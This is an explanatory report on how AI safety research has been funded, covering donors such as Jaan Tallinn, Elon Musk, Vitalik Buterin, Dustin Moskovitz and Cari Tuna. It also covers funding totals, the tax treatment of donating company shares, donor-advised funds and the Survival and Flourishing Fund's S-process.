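# Philanthropic money for AI safety: the fortunes that paid for the field and the shares in AI companies that may pay for it next

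## What AI safety philanthropy pays for and how shares become grants

AI safety means research, policy work and training aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry about harms ranging from criminals using a model to design a bioweapon to humans losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic), universities and government institutes do part of this work. Nonprofits do much of the rest, and for most of the field's history a handful of people who got rich from technology and cryptocurrency have funded them. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff now own shares worth far more than all those gifts combined, and say that much of this wealth will go to charity.

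### What the nonprofits do

Technical researchers study how to train a model to do what its makers intend, how to read the computation inside it (interpretability), and how to stop a model that nobody fully trusts from doing damage (control). Groups such as Apollo Research test finished models, for instance to see whether they will deceive the people supervising them. Lawyers and policy analysts draft rules and brief officials. Few people have the skills for any of this, so organisations such as BlueDot Impact run courses for newcomers and have recently begun paying some of them to change careers. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from Manifund, which is also one of the smaller funders.

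Hardly any of this work has a paying customer. A safety technique helps everyone once its inventors publish it, nobody buys policy papers, and the trainees have no money. AI companies sometimes pay for tests of their own models, but then the tester depends on the company it is testing. So the nonprofits raise donations. FAR.AI, a research group, is a typical case. It reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, had committed more than $30 million to it in 2025.

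Many of the donors came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar. It took shape in the late 2000s around groups like GiveWell, which looks for charities that save the most lives for the money, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. Some members of the movement then argued that the same reasoning favoured preventing disasters that could kill billions or end civilisation, partly because so few people were working on them that an extra dollar would go further. They ranked advanced AI among the most important of these risks. Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

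### How much money there is

Spending on AI safety was small until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism put it at about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, counted about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. The main funders' published grants for 2024 add up to about $111 million. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $63.6 million of that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million. About $23 million of the total came from government and industry programmes, leaving about $88 million from philanthropy.

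For the two years since, Manifund gives these figures, many of them best guesses from public information:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
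| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | | $32m | $138m |
| Sum | | about $570m | about $1,850m |

The sixfold difference between the 2024 and 2025 figures is not a reliable measure of growth, because the two count different things. The 2024 sum left out small funds, private gifts and most academic money, and it counted only part of what the large funders gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, now reports $41 million of giving for that year, three times the amount included in the sum. The 2025 column includes everything from two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. It is also incomplete, as Manifund notes that Coefficient's public database omits some large grants, such as $160 million to an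 organisation called Resolution.

The figures in the 2026 column are even less certain. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation to all catastrophic risks, the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of AI safety grants by 1 November, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another to distribute. A stricter estimate from the middle of the year is about $1.6 billion, with $1.2 billion from Coefficient (more than Coefficient's own figure) and $400 million from everyone else. The same estimate puts growth at about 1.6 times a year, which is hard to reconcile with a total that tripled in twelve months. The 2025 figures are probably too low, and 2026 is probably also an unusual year. The data only support a rough estimate of between $1 billion and $2 billion for 2026.

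Governments and companies also pay for safety work, mostly outside these totals. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute alongside philanthropists. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. In the United States two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association, set up an industry fund of just over $10 million that now seems to be winding down. The largest item is probably developers' spending on their own safety teams. An estimate based on headcounts and salaries put it at around $32 million a year for four companies in 2023. The figure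 is surely much larger now, but none of the tallies above includes it.

In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026) describes the giving that AI company shares may bring as a third wave, after the age of Carnegie and Rockefeller and that of Gates and Buffett. This giving might reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year, but it would go to every cause the donors care about, so AI safety would get only part of it.

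### From a share to a grant

Suppose an early Anthropic employee paid almost nothing for shares now worth $1 million and wants to use them to fund a safety researcher.

At first there may be only a pledge. Some pledges are binding contracts with a charity, but many are statements of intent that the giver can drop.

The donor must then sell the shares or give them away. While a company is private, its shares have no open market, and holders can usually sell only in a tender offer, which the company arranges. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but a listing normally brings a lock-up of some months, during which insiders may not sell their shares and often may not give them away. If the share price halves during that time, the value of the planned gift halves too.

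Once free to act, the employee either donates the shares or sells them and donates the cash. The gift often goes to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity called the sponsor. The gift is irrevocable and the sponsor owns it, but the employee keeps the right to recommend how the sponsor invests the money and who gets it. Most sponsors sell donated shares soon after receiving them.

Next, someone has to choose a recipient. The employee can do it alone, take advice from a grantmaker such as Longview, or send the money to a pooled fund, whose staff either choose the recipients or pass the money to others who do (regranting). Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators recommend grants to several donors at once, charges 5% on top of the grant. The recipient must also be legally eligible. A donor-advised fund cannot pay an independent researcher directly, so the researcher needs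 a charity willing to receive the grant and pass it on. The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the main source of small grants to individuals, but its managers closed it in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over paying individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy.

### Giving the shares or selling them first

Whether the employee gives shares or cash matters more than it may seem. Say the employee lives in California, has held the shares for over a year, has $4 million of other income and pays the top tax rates.

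Selling first triggers three taxes on a gain of practically the whole $1 million:

- federal long-term capital gains tax at 20%: $200,000
- federal net investment income tax at 3.8%: $38,000
- California income tax at 13.3%: $133,000

The tax is $371,000, which leaves $629,000 for the charity. If the employee donates the shares instead, nobody pays tax on the gain, and the charity sells the shares and keeps the full $1 million.

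The income tax deduction widens the gap. A donor who gives long-held shares to a public charity can deduct their full market value, up to 30% of income for the year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What value of property contributed to charity can be considered* (2024). Anything above the limit carries forward for up to five years. Since the start of 2026 the deduction has been slightly less generous: as CASE, an association for people who raise money for schools and universities, explains, the first 0.5% of income no longer counts, and each deducted dollar saves a top-bracket donor 35 cents instead of 37. On the direct gift the employee can therefore deduct $980,000 and saves $343,000. On the cash gift the deduction is $604,000 and the saving about $211,000. (California has a deduction of its own, which shrinks for high earners; these sums ignore it.)

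An employee who sells the shares and gives nothing keeps $629,000. Compared with that, giving the shares directly costs the employee $286,000 after the tax saving, or 29 cents for each dollar that reaches the charity. The other 71 cents is tax that federal and state governments do not collect. Selling first and then giving costs the employee 66 cents per dollar. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the whole system with a figure close to the 71 cents, saying that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar that an ultra-wealthy American donates. The arithmetic holds up, at least for someone who would otherwise have sold. It is weaker for a holder who would have kept the shares until death, since under current law the heirs would escape tax on the gain anyway. It also does not fit employees paid in restricted stock units, the usual form of pay in shares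 at large technology companies. These count as wages when they vest, so a gift avoids tax only on the growth since then.

### Four vehicles

A donor-advised fund is one of four common places to put the money, and they differ a good deal.

| | Private foundation | Public charity | Donor-advised fund | Limited liability company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout duty | About 5% of assets a year | None | None | None |
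| Disclosure | Public tax return with large donors and all grants | Public return with larger grants; donors' names stay private | Sponsor lists grants for all accounts together; donors' names stay private | None |
| Deduction for long-held shares | Market value if publicly traded, otherwise roughly cost; up to 20% of income | Market value, up to 30% of income | Same as public charity | None until the money goes to a charity |
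| Politics | No campaigns, almost no lobbying | No campaigns, limited lobbying | No campaigns; may fund charities that lobby | Lobbying and campaign spending both allowed |

A private foundation gives a family lasting control, since the family can choose the board, but it also comes with the most rules. In practice, the 5% payout minimum also works as a target, and the largest foundations only just exceed it, according to Cohn's *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (2026). Donors can deduct the full market value of shares given to a private foundation only if quotations are available on an established securities market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *May an individual take a deduction for charitable contributions to private foundations* (2024). An Anthropic founder who gave shares to a private foundation before the listing could therefore deduct only about what they had cost,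 which was nearly nothing. The listing removes that obstacle, though shares still under lock-up may not qualify.

Donor-advised funds never faced the obstacle, because their sponsors count as public charities. They also offer privacy. Helen Flannery, a critic of these funds quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context*, points out that sponsors do not have to reveal their major donors and report recipients only in aggregate, not by account. Flannery and Brian Mittendorf found that nearly 6% of the money leaving donor-advised funds goes to charities that lobby or have campaigning affiliates, compared with 3.6% of the money from other sources. In AI safety, where a good part of the work is policy, outsiders may see that a think tank received a grant through a large sponsor without learning whose money it was.

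Some donors give through a limited liability company, which is an ordinary business entity. Putting money into one brings no charitable deduction, but the company can do nearly anything, including invest in companies and pay for election advertising. A donor who wants to back candidates who favour AI regulation has to use something like this or a personal bank account, and can't have taken a charitable deduction on the money.

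### How fast donor-advised funds pay out

The lack of a payout duty would matter little if donor-advised funds distributed their money quickly, and they appear to. *The annual DAF report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025) puts their payout rate at 25.3% for fiscal year 2024, the latest available, about five times what a foundation must distribute.

Part of that comes from the formula, which divides the $64.9 billion the funds granted in the year by the roughly $256 billion they held at the start, giving 25.3%. Adding the $89.6 billion that came in during the year to the denominator would lower the rate to about 19%. According to *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly*, an earlier economics paper, the industry's method overstates the correct rate by more than half, and transfers from one donor-advised fund to another also inflate the grant totals.

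The rate also hides idle accounts because it pools all accounts together. If two of ten $1 million accounts give away everything and the other eight give nothing, the pooled rate is 20%, though no single account has a rate close to that. Identifying the idle accounts requires account-level data, which sponsors do not have to publish. The Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) used such data from 111 sponsors that volunteered it, covering more than 57,000 accounts. The average payout was 18% and the median was 9%. In a typical year 37% of accounts made no grant, and 22% made none from 2020 to 2022. Almost half of that 22% had opened in 2020 or later, however, and 54% of all accounts had granted at least half of their first contribution within three years.

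That study is a poor guide to AI fortunes, because almost half its accounts held less than $50,000 and only 7% held $1 million or more. An older study by some of the same researchers, summarised in DePaul University's *New data reveals the giving patterns underlying the growth of donor-advised funds*, found that accounts above $1 million held at least 85% of the assets and had lower median payout rates than small ones. A founder or very early employee could easily have an account above $100 million, but there is almost no data on accounts that large, because the sponsors in the 2024 study withheld about 63 accounts, most of them above $100 million, that outsiders might have identified.

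## Individual donors: Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin

### The first donors

For much of the 2000s, the AI safety field consisted of little more than one small nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with backing from the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins. He first meant to build a superhuman AI and only later concluded that making one safe was the harder problem. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the institute's best-known donor. In 2006 he offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000, and the institute lists the Thiel Foundation as having given about $1.6 million in total.

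In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, nearly ten times what Thiel's foundation had given in total. The terms let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of it a year until 2025.

The most important donor Yudkowsky recruited was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer. Tallinn was sceptical about the danger from AI until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

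### Tallinn's fortune and yearly giving

Tallinn made his first money as one of the programmers of Skype, which eBay bought for $2.6 billion in 2005 (CzechCrunch, *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*). He invested it in more than 100 startups and in cryptocurrency. The Estonian business daily Äripäev valued his wealth at €474 million in its 2024 rich list, which ranked him eighth in the country. On the day Anthropic listed, Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put the figure at €15.5 billion.

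Nearly all his giving so far dates from before that jump, and for five years he tied it to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) he publicly committed to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least the value of 20,000 ether at that year's lowest price. The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, so his minimum was $14.4 million, and he reported giving $22 million in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022). In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which raised the minimum to $42 million. He reported giving $51 million that year, plus $2 million for administration and software, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

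The formula let charities benefit when prices rose, and using the lowest price protected Tallinn from owing more than he could sell the tokens for on a bad day. He made some gifts in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2020) found that Faculty, a London AI company, had received 350 ether from him in 2018 and 50 bitcoins in 2020, together worth about $750,000 when he gave them. His investment company, Metaplanet, owned nearly 9% of Faculty at the time.

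Most of the money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the fund's homepage, shows these totals:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $5m | $20m | $16m | $33m | $41m | $35m |

They add up to $152 million. Tallinn also gives outside the fund, which is one reason his own figure for 2024 is higher than the fund's. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him among the backers of the developers' research fund.

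The limit on his giving changed over these years. In 2021 the fund had more money than its advisers could place, and none of them would have spent the second round's whole budget if given it. Tallinn wrote the next spring that the fund's process could not handle the amounts involved if ether held its price. By April 2025 he was calling the fund's money "ridiculously contested".

### How the S-process divides the money

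The fund allocates most of its money with a method that it calls the S-process, with S for simulation. Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch, who helps run the fund, and Oliver Habryka, who now heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. The point of it is to let a donor delegate to several people who disagree, without making them vote. A round lasts six to eight months and goes roughly like this:

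1. Tallinn picks the advisers (the fund calls them recommenders), partly at random from a list of people he thinks suitable.
2. The advisers read the applications and declare conflicts of interest. An adviser with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but cannot give it money.
3. For each applicant, every adviser states how valuable the first dollar would be, how many dollars the applicant could use before another one did no good, and how the value falls in between.
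4. The advisers meet several times to argue about the cases where they differ most, and they revise their numbers.
5. Tallinn goes through their notes and recordings of the discussions, then rates the advisers in the same way, by how valuable it would be to let each of them direct a first dollar, a millionth dollar and so on.
6. Software hands out the budget in steps of $1,000. Each step goes to the adviser whom Tallinn rates highest at that point, and from there to the applicant which that adviser rates highest. The software then lowers both ratings and takes the next step.
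7. Tallinn can change the result. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* is explicit that funders always have the final say.

In the simplest case, the value of the next dollar falls linearly and equals a × (1 − x/b), where a is the value of the first dollar, b is the amount at which more money stops being useful, and x is the total the applicant has received so far from all the advisers.

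Take a budget of $1 million, two advisers called Ana and Ben, whom the funder trusts equally, and three applicants.

| | Research lab | Think tank | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | first dollar 10, useful up to $500,000 | first dollar 6, useful up to $300,000 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | first dollar 4, useful up to $400,000 | first dollar 8, useful up to $400,000 |
| Grant | $440,000 | $240,000 | $320,000 |

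The software alternates between Ana and Ben. Ana's first $200,000 goes to the lab, which lowers the value she puts on the lab's next dollar from 10 to 6, the same value she puts on the think tank's first dollar. Ben's first $200,000 goes to the course, which lowers the value he puts on its next dollar from 8 to 4, also the value he puts on the think tank's first dollar. Each then divides the rest between their favourite and the think tank so that the next dollar is worth the same to them at either. Each directs $500,000 in total, and the think tank gets $60,000 through Ana and $180,000 through Ben.

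The largest grant therefore goes to a lab that Ben considers worthless. An applicant needs only one enthusiastic adviser, which favours unusual projects over ones that nobody objects to, and no adviser has to evaluate every applicant.

The funder's opinion of the advisers affects the grants less than one might expect. If the funder trusts Ana more and lets her direct $600,000, she pays for more of the think tank, Ben pays for less of it, and the three grants stay the same. This is true for any budget for Ana between $440,000 and $680,000, because each adviser responds to what the other has already paid for. Outside that range, one of them stops funding the think tank and the grants change.

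The method favors applicants who can describe a plausible large budget over those who ask for less. If the course persuades Ben that it could use $800,000 rather than $400,000, his rating of it falls half as fast, and he puts his whole $500,000 there. The course gains $180,000, while the lab and the think tank lose $90,000 each, although nobody has changed their mind about how good a first dollar would be. Advisers who notice this can correct for it by setting a lower limit or bending the curve, but that takes effort.

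The main process takes over half a year, so the fund also lets selected people make quick grants in advance. Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, described receiving $200,000 of Tallinn's money to distribute to charities as he saw fit. A speculation grant now also qualifies its recipient for the main process, and the fund counts it towards whatever amount the advisers later recommend.

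Habryka is proud of the method, but in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* he called the fund that uses it risk-averse and opinionated about what it allows, and said this had kept the system from coming to fruition.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

In 2024 the main round paid out $19.86 million, all of it from Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A second round of $4.1 million went to hardware-enabled guarantees, features built into AI chips that would let outsiders verify or limit how the chips' owners use them.

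The next year's round was much larger. The fund recommended $34.33 million, after expecting to recommend between $10 million and $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve advisers took part, three of them anonymously. The fund assigned six to a main track, three to a track for projects that protect freedom and three to a track for projects that promote fairness. In practice the advisers crossed these boundaries freely. The three freedom advisers had a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million but directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the main track.

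According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of the total, roughly $29 million, went to AI, and 7% went to preventing pandemics and other biological risks. The largest grant, $2.035 million, went to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI Policy Institute received $1.635 million and MIRI $1.607 million.

MIRI's grant shows how the conflict rule works and how small the field is. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were two of the six main-track advisers. The main track gave MIRI $46,000 and the freedom track gave it $1.561 million, or 97% of the grant. This broke no rules, and the freedom advisers may have funded MIRI because they liked its work. But the people who judge applications in one round often lead or work with organisations that apply in the same round or the next, and barring them from judging their own cases does not remove their ties to the other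 advisers.

The 2025 round also had a thirteenth, artificial adviser, whose ratings were the average of everyone else's. In the example above, allocating the whole million by the average of Ana's and Ben's curves would move about $35,000 to the think tank, the one applicant they both like, mostly from the lab. The real artificial adviser had $3.58 million to allocate and also favoured applicants that more than one adviser liked. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, which no single track had rated nearly as highly.

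Tallinn would pay nearly $10 million of the recommended money only if other donors also gave. Applicants could choose such a matching pledge in return for a better rating from the software, and MIRI took $1.392 million of its grant in this form. The fund wants its grantees to depend less on Tallinn, and has also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which shows other donors where the advisers would have put more money with a larger budget.

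For 2026 Tallinn planned to give $14 million to $28 million in the main round and another $6 million to $12 million in three new themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The fund scheduled the main results for September and payment before the end of the year. The combined maximum of $40 million is well below Manifund's forecast for the fund, which also counts money from Moskovitz. The plans are a poor guide to actual giving, since the 2024 main round and both rounds of 2020 also exceeded their estimated ranges, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

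### Tallinn and Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and started Anthropic. Tallinn, who knew Amodei through MIRI, contacted him at once. He led the company's first large funding round, a $124 million Series A, according to Anthropic's announcement. The round valued the company at $461 million according to the data firm PitchBook, or $623 million according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Tallinn invested again in 2022, for a total of about $60 million across the two rounds.

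He told Semafor that he put money into a technology he feared "to displace money that doesn't care". The reasoning was that an AI company will find investors anyway, so it is better if one of them worries about the risks. Before the deal he asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital firms, so that his investment would replace another investor's and not add money that sped up AI development, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. He had used much the same strategy with DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, where he was an early investor and a board member. People familiar with the Anthropic deal told CNBC that he did not expect it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*.

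The argument has two parts, and either could be wrong. The first, that the money made no difference to the speed of AI development, holds only if the rival offers were real, about as large, and on terms Amodei would have accepted. If some of the $124 million would not have come from anyone else, Tallinn helped a new competitor enter the race. He saw this at the time. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was great, but that "this is proliferation".

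The second part is that an investor who cares can influence the company. Tallinn did not take a board seat himself, but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, as someone who shared his worries. By 2023 he thought the strategy had not worked, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed." The Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Anthropic said that it does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than its competitors, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing what it does, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

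Neither part of the argument depended on the investment making money, but it has made far more than he seems to have planned. Later funding rounds diluted his share, which Forbes estimates at 1.15%. The exact figure is not public, and estimates of the stake's value differ by billions of dollars. At 1.15%, the stake was worth about $11.1 billion after the private round of May 2026, $15.6 billion at the listing price of $83 a share and $21 billion when trading opened at $111.50. Five days later the shares briefly traded below $83. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of the stake by about $188 million, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in total from 2019 to 2025.

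Tallinn cannot spend any of it yet. Ámbito reports that Anthropic restricts sales by certain holders of more than 0.5% for up to a year. His pledge tied his giving to ether and expired at the end of 2024, so it does not cover these shares. At the listing price, giving away 1% of the stake each year would come to $156 million a year, three times his total giving for 2024.

### Elon Musk's $10 million

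In January 2015 Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old. The institute had just published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called for work on keeping AI systems robust and beneficial. The gift was more than the whole field spent in 2017.

Musk left the choice of projects to an open competition run by the institute. Nearly 300 teams applied, and a panel of AI researchers reviewed the proposals. In July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million in total, including roughly $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several teams, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, studied how an AI system could learn what people want by observing their behaviour.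 Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, Heather Roff on keeping autonomous weapons under human control, and a MIRI researcher on keeping very capable systems aligned with human interests.

Much of this was ordinary academic computer science with a safety question attached. That was partly intentional, as the competition gave university researchers a respectable reason to work on a subject that many of their colleagues regarded as science fiction. Most of the grants ran for up to three years. In 2018 the institute awarded a further $2 million from Musk's gift to ten projects on more general AI systems. By then Musk had put much more money into OpenAI, which he helped found at the end of 2015.

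### Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

Six years after Musk's gift, the Future of Life Institute received one from Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, that was on paper more than sixty times larger. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency with a dog as its mascot, had sent half of all their tokens to his public wallet without his asking, partly as a publicity stunt. The price soared in May 2021. Buterin destroyed most of the tokens and gave most of the rest to the institute and a COVID relief fund in India. The same month, he gave MIRI about $4 million in ether.

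The institute's tokens were worth $665 million at the market price when they arrived, but selling a large part of a token's supply normally drives the price down long before the sale is finished. Buterin has since written that he expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for them. By his account it raised about $500 million, roughly three-quarters of their market value on arrival. Selling later might have raised far less, because the token lost most of its value after its peak that autumn.

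Within weeks the institute announced a multi-year programme of $25 million in grants on existential risks (risks of human extinction or permanent collapse), which also pays for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in AI safety named after Buterin. It spent other money on public campaigns and on staff who lobby in Washington and Brussels, and moved a large part of the proceeds to affiliated nonprofits. Most of the gift became something like an endowment. If $500 million earns 5% a year above inflation, its owners can spend $25 million every year indefinitely, as much as the whole first grant programme.

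Buterin donated on the understanding that the institute planned to address a range of threats to humanity. He has objected to its later emphasis on political and cultural campaigns, arguing that large pools of money in politics can easily backfire. Defenders of the institute could answer that research grants alone would not slow down companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and that few other AI safety donors were free to campaign.

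### Who chose the recipients and how long the money lasted

Musk and Buterin each entrusted their money to the Future of Life Institute. The institute left most decisions about Musk's money to academic reviewers, while its own leaders could decide whether to use Buterin's to fund researchers, hire lobbyists or build savings. Tallinn, by contrast, stays involved in every funding round. He selects the advisers, sets how much money each can direct and may overrule the outcome, though he leaves most of the judgement about individual applicants to them. He also co-founded the institute, so the three fortunes brought the field fewer independent points of view than the number of donors might suggest.

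Musk's $10 million paid for about five years of projects, and he made no second gift of that kind. Tallinn's support has lasted much longer, but his grantees mostly have to reapply each year, and he could end the rounds at any time. Buterin's gift is the most secure of the three because the institute has already sold the tokens. It no longer depends on their price or on his approval, which also means he has no say over the campaigns he dislikes.

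## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for a permanent staff, which numbered close to 150 by the end of 2024, whereas Tallinn relies on a dozen or so outside advisers in each grant round. By most counts, that staff now directs more AI safety money than all other philanthropic funders combined. The organization has changed its name three times and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

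### Good Ventures and GiveWell

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and left four years later to start Asana, which makes software for managing work. He met Tuna, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, on a blind date in 2009, and in 2011 they founded Good Ventures to give away most of their wealth. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna recall that most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't help much because they had no favourite cause. They found it more useful to talk to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who told them that adding iodine to salt prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability for very little money.

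Tuna joined GiveWell's board in 2011. By the following summer, GiveWell and Good Ventures shared a list of priorities and a process for requests, and sometimes interviewed the same job candidates, though each kept full control of its own money. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, noted that hardly anyone else worked this way, possibly because it was a bad idea. The two had therefore agreed in advance that if they could not settle a disagreement, each would spend its own funds as it chose.

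They called the joint project GiveWell Labs. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017, according to the EA Forum's history of the organisation. Good Ventures never hired staff. Open Philanthropy recommended grants and the couple funded them. In the first years, an email to Tuna was enough to get a grant approved.

The couple have put money into the Good Ventures foundation much faster than it has paid it out. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, it took in $6.1 billion in contributions between mid-2012 and mid-2024, paid out $1.6 billion and ended with assets of $7.9 billion. In the last of those years it distributed $377 million, about 5.5% of its average assets and slightly above the legal minimum. The filings don't cover all of the couple's giving, some of which goes through other channels. By November 2025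 they had given away more than $4 billion, and they say they want to spend nearly all of their wealth in their lifetimes.

### Why it took up AI

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the group that became MIRI. Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he now took the risk from AI seriously. He explained that he had been doubtful partly because the institute's staff thought they might build a general artificial intelligence themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

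Open Philanthropy chose its causes by asking how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little money others spend on it, and whether more money would help. Its report *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* quotes Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He expected mostly good results, with some chance of a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. AI did well on the first two questions because its effects could be so large and very few philanthropists were paying attention to it. The case for funding it was weaker on the third question, since nobody could measure whether a grant lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy had to accept that it might never find out.

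Alexander Berger, now the organisation's chief executive, had come to research global health and was a bit sceptical of the interest in AI (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she was glad to have people working on AI safety but for years did not feel their urgency. She changed her mind gradually, as AI improved and because she trusted the colleagues closest to the subject. For much of the first decade, the field's largest funder therefore acted on the conviction of Karnofsky and a few others, and Tuna, one of its donors, deferred to them.

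### How a grant is made

A programme officer, who specialises in one area, looks for projects, invites proposals or encourages someone to start an organisation. The officer then investigates the people, the plan and the budget, and records predictions about the grant's results that staff can check later. In global health, the officer can often estimate the benefit per dollar. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that such formal estimates are less useful for AI risk, so officers set intermediate goals, compare proposals and rank them. If the officer's superiors agree, Good Ventures or another donor pays. Large grants often run for two to five years, which lets the recipient sign leases and hire people.

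Calls for proposals are meant to reach people the officers don't already know. Open Philanthropy published one for technical AI safety research in early 2025, with a list of research directions and at least $40 million to spend within a few months. It had launched its first call for AI policy work the year before.

Coefficient Giving now approves grants much faster. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant needs the active consent of only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. By comparison, Tallinn's main grantmaking process takes more than half a year. The drawback of Coefficient Giving's faster approval is that fewer people see a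 weak proposal before it is funded, and the grants are now larger.

### How much it spends on AI

| Year | Coefficient's own figure | Outside tallies | Share of the field in those tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $64m | 57%, or 72% without government and industry money |
| 2025 | $351m | $409m | 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1,000m | $1,000m to $1,200m | 54% to 75% |

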